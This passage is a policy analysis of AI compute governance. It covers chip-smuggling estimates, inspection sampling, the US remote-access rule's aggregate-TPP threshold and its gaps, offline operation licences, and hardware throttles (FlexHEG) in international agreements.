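Inspectors can count chips directly, but there are few inspectors. The US had eight export-control officers at embassies worldwide in 2025, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The US expected to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress approves the budget. Southeast Asia, a main route for smuggled chips, had one officer, in Singapore.

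Visits can also fail to detect missing chips. In December 2025, an officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to a US indictment, the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors allege that it had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The case is still pending.

Comparing deliveries with the chips on site can reveal that some are missing. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may not have gone to China, but without the import records, nobody would have known they were missing.

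An inspector with a good register would not need to see every chip. Suppose the inspector picks *k* serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, the chance of noticing is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

At Megaspeed, where about 37% of the imported chips were not at the catalogued sites, ten random checks would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% of a company's chips were missing, a 95% chance would take about 300 checks. These figures hold only if the inspector can identify each chip. The chip itself would need to prove its identity, for example by signing a message with a key stored in its hardware, because a sticker on the case isn't enough.

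### How many chips escape the count

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached that number by combining two estimates. The first starts from court cases and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly 90% of that total comes from the missing Megaspeed chips and a US case in which prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI lowers the total to allow for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. This gives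 a median of about 530,000.

The scaling matters most, and it depends on Epoch AI's assumption that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, with a range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI bases its assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The second way starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by how many chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a vendor. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

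Other estimates fall in a similar range, as the next table shows. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the earliest estimate by extrapolating from known cases (CNAS 2025).

| Estimate | Period covered | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Aqib Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
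| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree, but they are not fully independent. Zakaria built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese vendors largely from the same source. Customs records provide a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100 equivalents through Malaysia alone.

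Estimates from late 2026 are higher. IFP calculated in October that smuggled chips supply about 22% of China's AI computing power this year, and chips rented abroad another 24%. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, IFP put China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, so the smuggled part would be equivalent to about 1 million.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, but it doesn't give a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* uses each chip's rated power to convert this to 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s. If SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centres, which Epoch AI puts at about twice the chips' rating, both numbers would be about half as large.

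Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". That figure leaves out smuggling that never reached a court. Even half a percent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be 100,000, or about 5% of what China had.

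### Gathering chips in monitored sites

The strictest way to keep count is to keep all the chips at a limited number of monitored sites. In the arrangement that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors have continuous access to each site, cameras and power meters record activity there, and declared work can be rerun to check the declaration. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the hardware switched off.

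Of the eight proposals they compare, only a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) requires this. MIRI is a US research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also cap chip production. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its monitoring starts at the equivalent of 16 H100s, or two ordinary servers. Aguirre's requirement for remote permission starts at roughly 1,000.

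Most existing chips would enter the monitored sites because their owners declared them. Finding the rest would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory conclude that sites become much harder to detect as they get smaller, mainly because smaller sites use ordinary cooling equipment.

| H100 equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellite images reveal it? |
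|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Common air-conditioning units | No |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single piece of software, which detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test did not involve owners who were trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that such an owner could conceal 10,000 chips, and that nobody could rule out a hidden site with even 100,000.

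Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

The analysis focuses on the largest single cluster that someone could hide. That measure is sensible for training but understates the problem for inference, because a million hidden chips in 10,000 containers of 100 could produce about as many tokens as the same chips in one building. However, 10,000 sites need more staff and deliveries than one, which creates more chances for someone to report them.

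The MIRI threshold of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants much more than on satellites to enforce it. Sixteen H100s are still useful. They have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, more than twice the size of Kimi K2.6's weights, and would produce about 45,000 tokens per second at the LMSYS rate for a somewhat smaller model. An owner could also keep 15 chips at each of many sites and stay below the threshold, unless the agreement counted all the sites together.

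Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, states need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. The hidden stock would shrink as chips failed. With the five-year average lifetime that Epoch AI assumes, a little over half would still work after four years. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let each hidden chip do more, so the threshold would have to fall and inspectors would need to look for smaller sites.

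## Limits written on total computing power

A ceiling on the number of chips counts every chip the same, whatever it can do. One B300 has more than 20 times the TPP of an H20, so a company allowed 1,000 chips would pick B300s if it could get them. A regulator can avoid this by capping the sum of the chips' computing power. US export rules call that sum the aggregate TPP:

$$A = \sum_i n_i \, \mathrm{TPP}_i$$

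Here *n* is the number of chips of type *i*. Under a cap on *A*, many slow chips count the same as a few fast ones. If a throttle cuts each chip's TPP by 80%, an owner can restore the original total with five times as many chips, but a cap set at that total stops further purchases.

A throttle changes the sum only if it lowers the manufacturer's stated peak arithmetic speed. The Princeton throttles would leave that peak unchanged, so an owner of throttled chips would reach the cap with the same number of chips as before but produce fewer tokens.

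### The US rule on rented chips

The US government has used aggregate TPP to limit the computing power Chinese companies can rent. From October 2023, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China. It was unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power, and operators in South-East Asia built data centres to serve Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

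The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the bureau collects comments. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

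Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. At the LMSYS rate of 2,800 tokens per second per chip, 758 H100s running only decode would produce about 180 billion tokens a day. That is about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in 2025, though the two figures are for different models.

Above the threshold, the bureau reviews applications case by case and may approve any amount, so the threshold is not a cap. Below it, this part of the rule requires no licence, although other controls may. One such control, added by the same rule, requires a licence to send any quantity of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), these reports must give the TPP and quantity of the chips.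 The bureau will therefore be able to add up part of the computing power in those countries.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and whoever holds them needs a licence. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" before the rule have 90 days to get a licence. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that the rule does not define "significant volume".

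The threshold does not apply to chips in US data centres, because they have not left the country. It also exempts systems used only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social media companies do, provided the exporter reports them to the bureau. A Chinese company could therefore rent far more than 758 H100s in Malaysia to choose which videos to show its users, but the operator would need a licence if the company later used them to run a chatbot.

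### Which chips count

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the sum covers chips in export category 3A090, except separately sold high-bandwidth memory, and computers in category 4A090 that contain such chips. The H100, H200 and Blackwell chips all count, as does the A100, whose TPP of 4,992 is just over the 4,800 threshold.

The H20's specifications put it narrowly outside category 3A090. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a processor area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of 2.9. The category's lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send H20s to China or to Chinese companies, but did not change the category.

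A data centre outside China with 20,000 H20s could therefore rent all of them to one Chinese company, and their 47 million TPP would not count towards the sum. The bureau could also close this gap by letter, because the new rule lets it notify individual companies that they need a licence for specified items.

### Several customers, several sites

The rule is ambiguous about whether the threshold applies to each customer or to their combined total. Suppose a data centre rents 5 million TPP to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. The operator needs a licence if it has to add these together, which makes 15 million TPP, but not if each customer counts separately.

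The bureau's introduction to the rule is unclear about whether customers' access is counted separately or together. It describes the test once as supplying "companies" and once as supplying "an entity" based in a listed country. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, considers the question unresolved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, which suggests a combined total. A careful operator would probably add its customers' access together until the bureau clarifies the rule.

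Counting chips that a customer uses only part of the time is another problem. The threshold concerns access to computing power, and TPP is a peak rate, so on a plain reading the hours of use don't matter. A company that rents 757 H100s around the clock is below the threshold, while one that rents 2,000 for eight hours a day is above it, even though the second company uses fewer chip-hours.

Separate sites count together if they are "linked data centers" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Data centers are linked if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings.

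Unlinked sites each have their own threshold. A Chinese company that wanted the equivalent of 20,000 H100s could rent up to 757 in each of 27 unlinked data centres without crossing the threshold at any of them. It would also have to stay at or below 50% of each data centre's total computing power, because the bureau now reads its 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a covered company uses more than that. Each of the 27 sites would therefore need at least 1,514 H100s, with half of its capacity going to others.

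Splitting a rental this way suits inference better than training, because sites that train one model together would almost certainly be "linked". For inference, the company could put a copy of its model at each site and send every request to whichever site was free. Its own software would then balance workloads between the sites, which might make them "linked" too. But each operator would not necessarily know about the other 26, and a supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use.

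The bureau has made it harder for suppliers to claim they didn't know about a prohibited use. A supplier must ask what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The rule also covers access through intermediaries, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. These checks can reveal who a customer is, but they won't easily reveal what that customer rents elsewhere. A regulator could find out by collecting every operator's rental records and adding them up by customer.

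Chinese companies now rent so much computing power that splitting it up would be difficult. IFP's estimates for 2026 imply that they use the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s abroad. Keeping all of it below the threshold would take about 1,460 unlinked sites, which is more than the highest estimate of the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Smaller sites would work, but few companies could manage hundreds of rental contracts without attracting attention. If the bureau enforces the rule, the total that China rents could fall substantially, but one determined company could still have tens of thousands of chips.

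The courts may decide whether the bureau can enforce the rule. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The bureau calls the rule a "logical extension" of its controls on physical chips.

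### The country allocations of January 2025

An earlier US rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have capped the computing power that whole countries could import. It divided the world into three groups. The US and 18 allies could have advanced chips without limit, while China and other embargoed countries could expect to be refused them. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), and could receive up to twice that if its government made security commitments to the US.

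An allocation of 790 million TPP would have covered about 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of the faster B200s. Because the limit was set in TPP, a country couldn't have imported more total computing power by choosing faster chips, as it could under a limit on the number of chips.

All ordinary importers in a country shared one cumulative allocation, so splitting a purchase between several companies or sites would not have increased the amount available. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) described this as a race between importers for the available quota.

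Two exceptions would have weakened the cap. The first, for small orders, let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the country's allocation. Thirty recipients using this exception in full would have imported as much in a year as the country's whole allocation.

The second exception was for companies that met US security standards. A certified company from a middle-group country could obtain more than six times its country's default allocation, or at least 300,000 H100s. A company from the US or certain allied countries had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Because these limits were proportions, a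 company that doubled its fleet could double the number of chips in each country.

The US government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed the allocations. The new threshold of 12 million TPP and the old exception of 26.9 million measure different things, although lawyers have compared them and called the new threshold much stricter. The old exception limited how much one recipient could receive in a year, so a recipient could have accumulated about 5,100 H100s in three years. The new threshold limits how much computing power a company can access at any one time, and it applies only to companies from the listed countries.

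The allocations were closer to a limit on total computing power, because they added up nearly all the hardware that a country's ordinary importers received. They applied regardless of who used the hardware, so a data centre in a middle-group country could reach the cap while serving only local hospitals. The new rule depends on the user's nationality, which fits its aim better but requires information that customs records don't contain.

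### Why the unit matters

TPP measures arithmetic speed, but decode speed usually depends on memory bandwidth. Two fleets with the same aggregate TPP can therefore generate text at very different rates. The next table shows how many chips of each type are needed to pass 12 million TPP, and their combined memory bandwidth. One petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million | Total memory bandwidth, petabytes per second |
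|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 1.8 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.7 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.5 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 3.6 |
| A100 (80 gigabytes) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 4.9 |
| H20 (does not count under the rule) | 2,368 | 5,068 | 20.3 |

The chip counts for the first four come from the National Law Review, and the rest follow from the chips' specifications: 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, 2.04 for the A100 and 4.0 for the H20. (The B300's TPP varies between versions. At 60,000, the limit is 201 chips.)

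At the same aggregate TPP, A100s have nearly twice the bandwidth of H100s, and H20s have eight times the bandwidth of H100s. The next table uses Erdil's formula to convert this into token rates for Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers. The first decode column assumes 32 requests per batch and prompts short enough to ignore the KV cache. The second assumes that each request has 8,000 tokens in its cache, which take up about 2.6 gigabytes, and gives the fleet's maximum output at any batch size. All figures are theoretical maximums, in millions of tokens per second.

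| Fleet | Prefill | Decode, 32 requests | Decode, 8,000-token caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 5.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2,404 A100s | 5.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 5,068 H20s | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The three fleets process prompts equally fast, so TPP is a good unit for prefill. In decode, the H20s produce about eight times as many tokens as the H100s with small batches, and more than five times as many with long prompts. With short prompts and batches above 300 requests, the three fleets would be about equal, because arithmetic would limit all of them.

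A cap on aggregate TPP gives owners who mainly generate text a reason to choose chips with low TPP and high memory bandwidth. It also gives manufacturers a reason to design such chips, as Nvidia did with the H20 after the 2023 thresholds. The tradeoff is that a fleet of these chips needs more space, power and networking.

A regulator could also cap total memory bandwidth. If the limit were 2.54 petabytes per second, the bandwidth of 758 H100s, an owner could have only about 630 H20s or 1,240 A100s. But a cap on bandwidth alone would allow 317 B300s, which have 17 million TPP in total and could process prompts over 40% faster than the H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security already uses both TPP and memory bandwidth in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, but it limits bandwidth only per chip, not in total.

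### More output from the same computing power

Even a well-chosen unit measures hardware, and the number of tokens a given amount of hardware can produce keeps rising. Part of the gain comes from using numbers with fewer bits. An H100 has the same TPP with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but it runs twice as fast and the model takes up half the memory. An owner who switches to 8-bit numbers can get up to twice the tokens from the same aggregate TPP, though the answers may be worse.

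Better serving software adds to this. Nvidia reported a gain of up to 1.6-fold between April and September 2026. If that rate continued, the gain would be about threefold in a year, though typical gains are probably smaller.

The largest gains may come from smaller models that do the work of earlier, larger ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates efficiency gains from prices. The price of reaching a given score on several benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The estimated gain in efficiency was about threefold a year after removing the fall in hardware prices and comparing only open models, to reduce the effect of competition on profit margins. Prices are an indirect measure, and companies sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks, so the gain on ordinary work could be lower.

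If the work done per unit of computing power triples each year, a fleet held at 12 million TPP could do nine times as much work of a given difficulty after two years. To keep the amount of work constant, a regulator would have to lower the cap to 4 million TPP after one year and 1.3 million, or about 84 H100s, after two. In the 1990s the US instead raised its computer thresholds repeatedly as hardware improved. Lowering the cap by two thirds each year would also bring many more companies under the rules each time.

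The gain is smaller for a company that always runs the newest and largest models, since those may need more operations per token and more tokens per answer. A fixed cap also leaves its holder further behind everyone else. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a fleet that stays the same size has about a sixth of its former share after two years. Whether the cap has become looser or tighter depends on its purpose, so a government worried about what a rival can do in absolute terms would have to lower it, while one that only wants to stay ahead could leave it unchanged.

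### Licences for a number of operations

A cap on aggregate TPP limits how much work a fleet could do at full speed, while offline licensing would limit the work its chips actually do. Each license would let a chip carry out a fixed number of operations, after which the chip would stop or slow down.

The issuer, which could be a government agency, writes a licence that identifies one chip and states how many operations it allows, then signs the licence with a secret key. The chip checks the signature, confirms that it has not used the same licence before and adds the operations to its balance. A counter then reduces the balance as the chip works. The process does not require an internet connection, because the owner can carry the licence to the data centre on a memory stick.

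The chip needs a tamper-resistant counter and a record of used licences that persists when the power is off. James Petrie proposed a minimal version in 2024 that would be installed as a firmware update. He found that the H100 appears to have the necessary security features already, but warned that someone with physical access and expensive equipment could defeat the mechanism.

If a single issuer controls all licences, it can cap the total by limiting the sum of the operations it grants. Suppose it gives chip *j* a licence for *Q* operations in a period of length *P*. The average rate of the whole fleet then cannot exceed

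$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_j Q_j$$

A limit on total operations does not depend separately on the number of chips. A fleet of 758 H100s running at full 16-bit speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days. An owner with ten times as many chips and the same total allowance could do no more work in the month, but could use the whole allowance in three days, at ten times the rate. Shorter licences would reduce such bursts, but the issuer would have to write more licences.

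Counting operations also removes most of the H20's advantage. Llama 3 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, excluding attention, so an allowance of 10<sup>24</sup> operations gives about 7 trillion tokens on either an H20 or an H100. Memory bandwidth affects how quickly the chip generates those tokens, but not the total. More efficient models would still produce more tokens from the same allowance.

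Smuggled chips would be less of a problem with licences than with a register. A chip missing from the records would stop working when its licence expired, unless the smuggler could break the lock or persuade the issuer to renew the licence. A cap on each company would be harder to enforce than a cap on the total, because a licence belongs to a chip and the chip's owner may rent it to anyone. To enforce a company cap, the issuer would need the same information about customers that the bureau now demands from data centres.

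The limit fails for chips that work without a licence. If *C* is the full speed of each such chip *k*, the bound on the average rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_j Q_j + \sum_k C_k$$

and the issuer controls only the first term. Take a country with 100,000 H100s that need licences and 50,000 that don't. If the issuer grants enough operations to run the licensed chips at 10% of full speed, the country's total is equivalent to 60,000 H100s, and five sixths of it comes from the chips without licences. Refusing all further licences would reduce the total only to 50,000.

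The second term includes every legacy chip whose owner has not installed an update and every chip below the issuer's threshold. If the issuer required licences only for chips in category 3A090, the H20 would not need one. Chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would not need one either. Huawei has no reason to build in a lock that the US government controls, and China could license Huawei's chips under its own scheme. Two issuers could cap the world's total only by agreeing on a combined sum and letting each check how many operations the other had granted.

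## Setting the per-chip limit and the chip count together

A party's total inference rate comes from four kinds of capacity: throttled chips that the regulator has counted, unthrottled chips that the regulator has missed, legacy chips, and chips rented from someone else. A limit on the total has to cover all four:

$$R \le N s r + U r + L r_L + H$$

*N* is the number of counted chips with a throttle, *r* is the rate of one such chip at full speed, and *s* is the fraction of that rate it keeps under the throttle. *U* is the number of missed chips, assumed for simplicity to be the same model. *L* is the number of legacy chips, each with a rate of *r<sub>L</sub>*, and *H* is the rate that the party can rent. The two sides are equal when every chip runs all the time.

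### Solving for a target rate

The company in the running example has chips that produce 2,000 tokens per second at full speed and 400 under an 80% throttle. If a regulator wants to limit the company to 20 million tokens per second, and the company has no other capacity, it can have 50,000 throttled chips.

Now suppose the company also has 5,000 legacy chips that produce 800 tokens per second each, and rents another 2 million tokens per second. The regulator suspects the company is hiding 1,000 unthrottled chips. These sources add up to 8 million tokens per second, which leaves 12 million for the throttled chips, so the company can have only 30,000 of them.

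The regulator could instead tighten the throttle without changing the number of chips. If the company already has 50,000 throttled chips, *s* has to fall from 0.2 to 0.12. But a throttle affects only the first term of the bound, so even stopping all 50,000 chips would leave 8 million tokens per second. A company with 25,000 legacy chips could reach the 20 million target with those chips alone.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to cluster size in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They see little purpose in holding controlled clusters below a certain speed if the world already has enough uncontrolled chips for anyone to build a cluster that fast.

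### How counting errors grow

Suppose the company has only throttled chips and missed ones, and write the missed chips as a share *m* of the counted fleet. The counted chips produce *Nsr*, which is the cap, and the missed ones add *mNr*. The total therefore exceeds the cap by

$$\frac{mNr}{Nsr} = \frac{m}{s}$$

With 50,000 counted chips and *m* = 5%, the 2,500 missed chips add 5 million tokens per second to the permitted 20 million, an excess of 25%. If the regulator tightens the throttle to *s* = 0.1, the missed chips still add 5 million, but the counted chips produce only 10 million, so the excess rises to 50%.

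A missed chip matters much less if its throttle still works, because it then adds no more than the per-chip limit. A counted chip with a broken throttle adds nearly as much excess as a missed chip without a working throttle. The next table gives the excess when each problem affects a number of chips equal to 5% of the counted fleet.

| Problem | Formula | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
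| Missed chips, no throttle | *m*/*s* | 25% | 50% | 500% |
| Counted chips, broken throttle | *m*(1 − *s*)/*s* | 20% | 45% | 495% |
| Missed chips, working throttle | *m* | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A regulator who can tolerate a 10% excess can therefore miss unthrottled chips equal to 2% of the counted fleet at *s* = 0.2, but only 0.1% at *s* = 0.01.

The required accuracy of the chip count depends on whether errors grow with the fleet. If the regulator keeps the total cap at 20 million tokens per second but allows 100,000 chips at *s* = 0.1, a 5% error means 5,000 missed chips instead of 2,500. If the company instead has a fixed hidden stock of 2,500 chips, it exceeds the cap by 25% under either arrangement.

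A chip count could realistically be off by 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million of the world's 20.2 million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. If all the others were throttled by 80% and the missing million were not, the world's total inference rate would be about 26% higher than the total calculated from the register. The error for a single country can be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips supplied roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. If only the other chips were throttled by 80%, China's true total would be 3.5 times the registered one.

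A state could deliberately let chips "go missing" and move them to a secret data centre, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It could plausibly deny this only if some chips ordinarily go missing, so reducing ordinary losses also makes cheating easier to recognise.

### Chips that enforce their own limits

The best protection against counting errors is a throttle that keeps working after the regulator has lost track of the chip. Petrie and colleagues propose a general system for this, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, secure processor that controls everything going in and out. The secure processor could enforce rules by blocking the chip's communications or reducing its power. If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger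 a response that erases its secret keys and permanently disables the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses.

The rules would be software, so they could change after the chip was sold. The secure processor would accept an update only if a set number of authorised parties had signed it, such as five out of seven governments. It could also require a new update every three months or so and stop the chip if none arrived. A regulator could use these updates to change *s* without replacing any hardware.

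The rules on a chip of this kind would still apply if it were smuggled. Aarne and Petrie conclude that this could reduce or remove the need to track who owns each chip, but only if nobody can tamper with the chips, the mechanism can block every violation, and chips without it pose no concern. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when governments first rely on the system.

A cap on total inference fails the second condition even if the hardware works perfectly. A throttle can limit a chip to 400 tokens per second, but the chip can't detect whether its owner has 50,000 chips or 500,000. A register, or an issuer who limits the total number of licensed operations, has to supply that information. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include limits on a chip's speed or number formats. Both come from researchers at MIRI, and both include a register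 of chip locations.

Aarne and Petrie would use the register partly to select chips for inspection, since no enclosure is perfectly tamper-proof. They would begin with a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records, and recall some of them to add the mechanism. To catch chips compromised in the factory, they suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. In the running example, 1,000 chips with disabled throttles would add 1.6 million tokens per second, or 8% of the cap.

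Nobody knows yet how secure such chips would be. Petrie and colleagues expect development to take several years and say it is unclear whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a later version of the proposal, early designs may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules.

### Reserve capacity

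A throttle holds a fleet's current output below the maximum its chips could produce if the throttle were removed. The company with 50,000 chips at *s* = 0.2 produces 20 million tokens per second but could produce 100 million at full speed. The difference is its reserve capacity. If an owner makes up for a tighter throttle by adding chips, the reserve grows. At *s* = 0.1, producing 20 million tokens per second takes 100,000 chips, which could produce 200 million at full speed.

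An owner can use this reserve much faster than it could buy and install new chips. How fast depends on the throttle. Someone who breaks into sealed enclosures may have to do it chip by chip, but a state that controls the signing keys could remove the throttle from its whole fleet with one update. Requiring rival governments to sign each update would prevent this, as long as the hardware is secure.

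With both limits, a regulator can set the present rate and the reserve separately. Suppose the company from the first example still has 8 million tokens per second from legacy, rented and missed chips. The regulator wants it to produce at most 20 million tokens per second now and at most 48 million if every throttle fails. The throttled chips can therefore supply at most 40 million at full speed, which limits the company to 20,000 of them. They can supply at most 12 million now, so *s* must be 0.3.

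Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models why reserves matter to an agreement between rivals. Two countries pause the development of more capable AI while one is six months ahead, but each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it waits two years, it has 16 times as much computing power and needs only 5.74 months. The leader then has less than half as long to detect the breach and respond, even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems hasn't changed.

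A shorter response time requires more spending on monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for the countries to accept 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, that point comes at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8.

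We can add a throttle to this model. Suppose the lagging country has made up for an 80% throttle by acquiring five times as many chips, and can secretly switch the throttle off. Doing so would immediately raise its computing power fivefold, equivalent to about 14 months of growth. The catch-up time at the start of the pause falls from 12 months to about eight, and the agreement lasts until about month 5 instead of month 18.9. With a 90% throttle and ten times as many chips, the jump is equivalent to 20 months of growth, and the agreement fails from the start.

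The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, and the model is about research progress rather than tokens. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact values. The catch-up time shrinks during the pause because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze each side's chips would keep the catch-up time constant.

### Whether a strict count makes the throttle redundant

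A regulator that can count chips accurately could allow fewer of them and let them run at full speed. Aarne and Petrie say that capping the total computing power in data centres would not need FlexHEG, because effective tracking of the chip supply chain would be enough.

The next table compares two fleets that each produce 20 million tokens per second.

| | 10,000 chips at full speed | 50,000 chips at *s* = 0.2 |
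|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 2.7 to 5 times as much |
| Output if all throttles fail | 20 million | 100 million |
| Extra output from missed unthrottled chips equal to 5% of the fleet | 1 million | 5 million |
| How to halve the total | Remove or switch off 5,000 chips | Lower *s* to 0.1 |
| Chips available for other work | 10,000 | 50,000, if the throttle spares that work |

The smaller fleet is cheaper, has no reserve and is less sensitive to errors in the count. If the regulator cares only about the total and can decide how many chips the company buys, the objection is right and there is little reason to add a throttle.

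The case for a throttle is stronger when the chips already exist. An owner would resist surrendering four fifths of a fleet, and a government would have to pay for the chips or seize them. A throttle also makes it easier to lower the total each year as models become more efficient. Limiting only the number of chips would mean removing thousands of them every year, whereas FlexHEG allows the same cut through an update, which the regulator can reverse if the cut is too deep.

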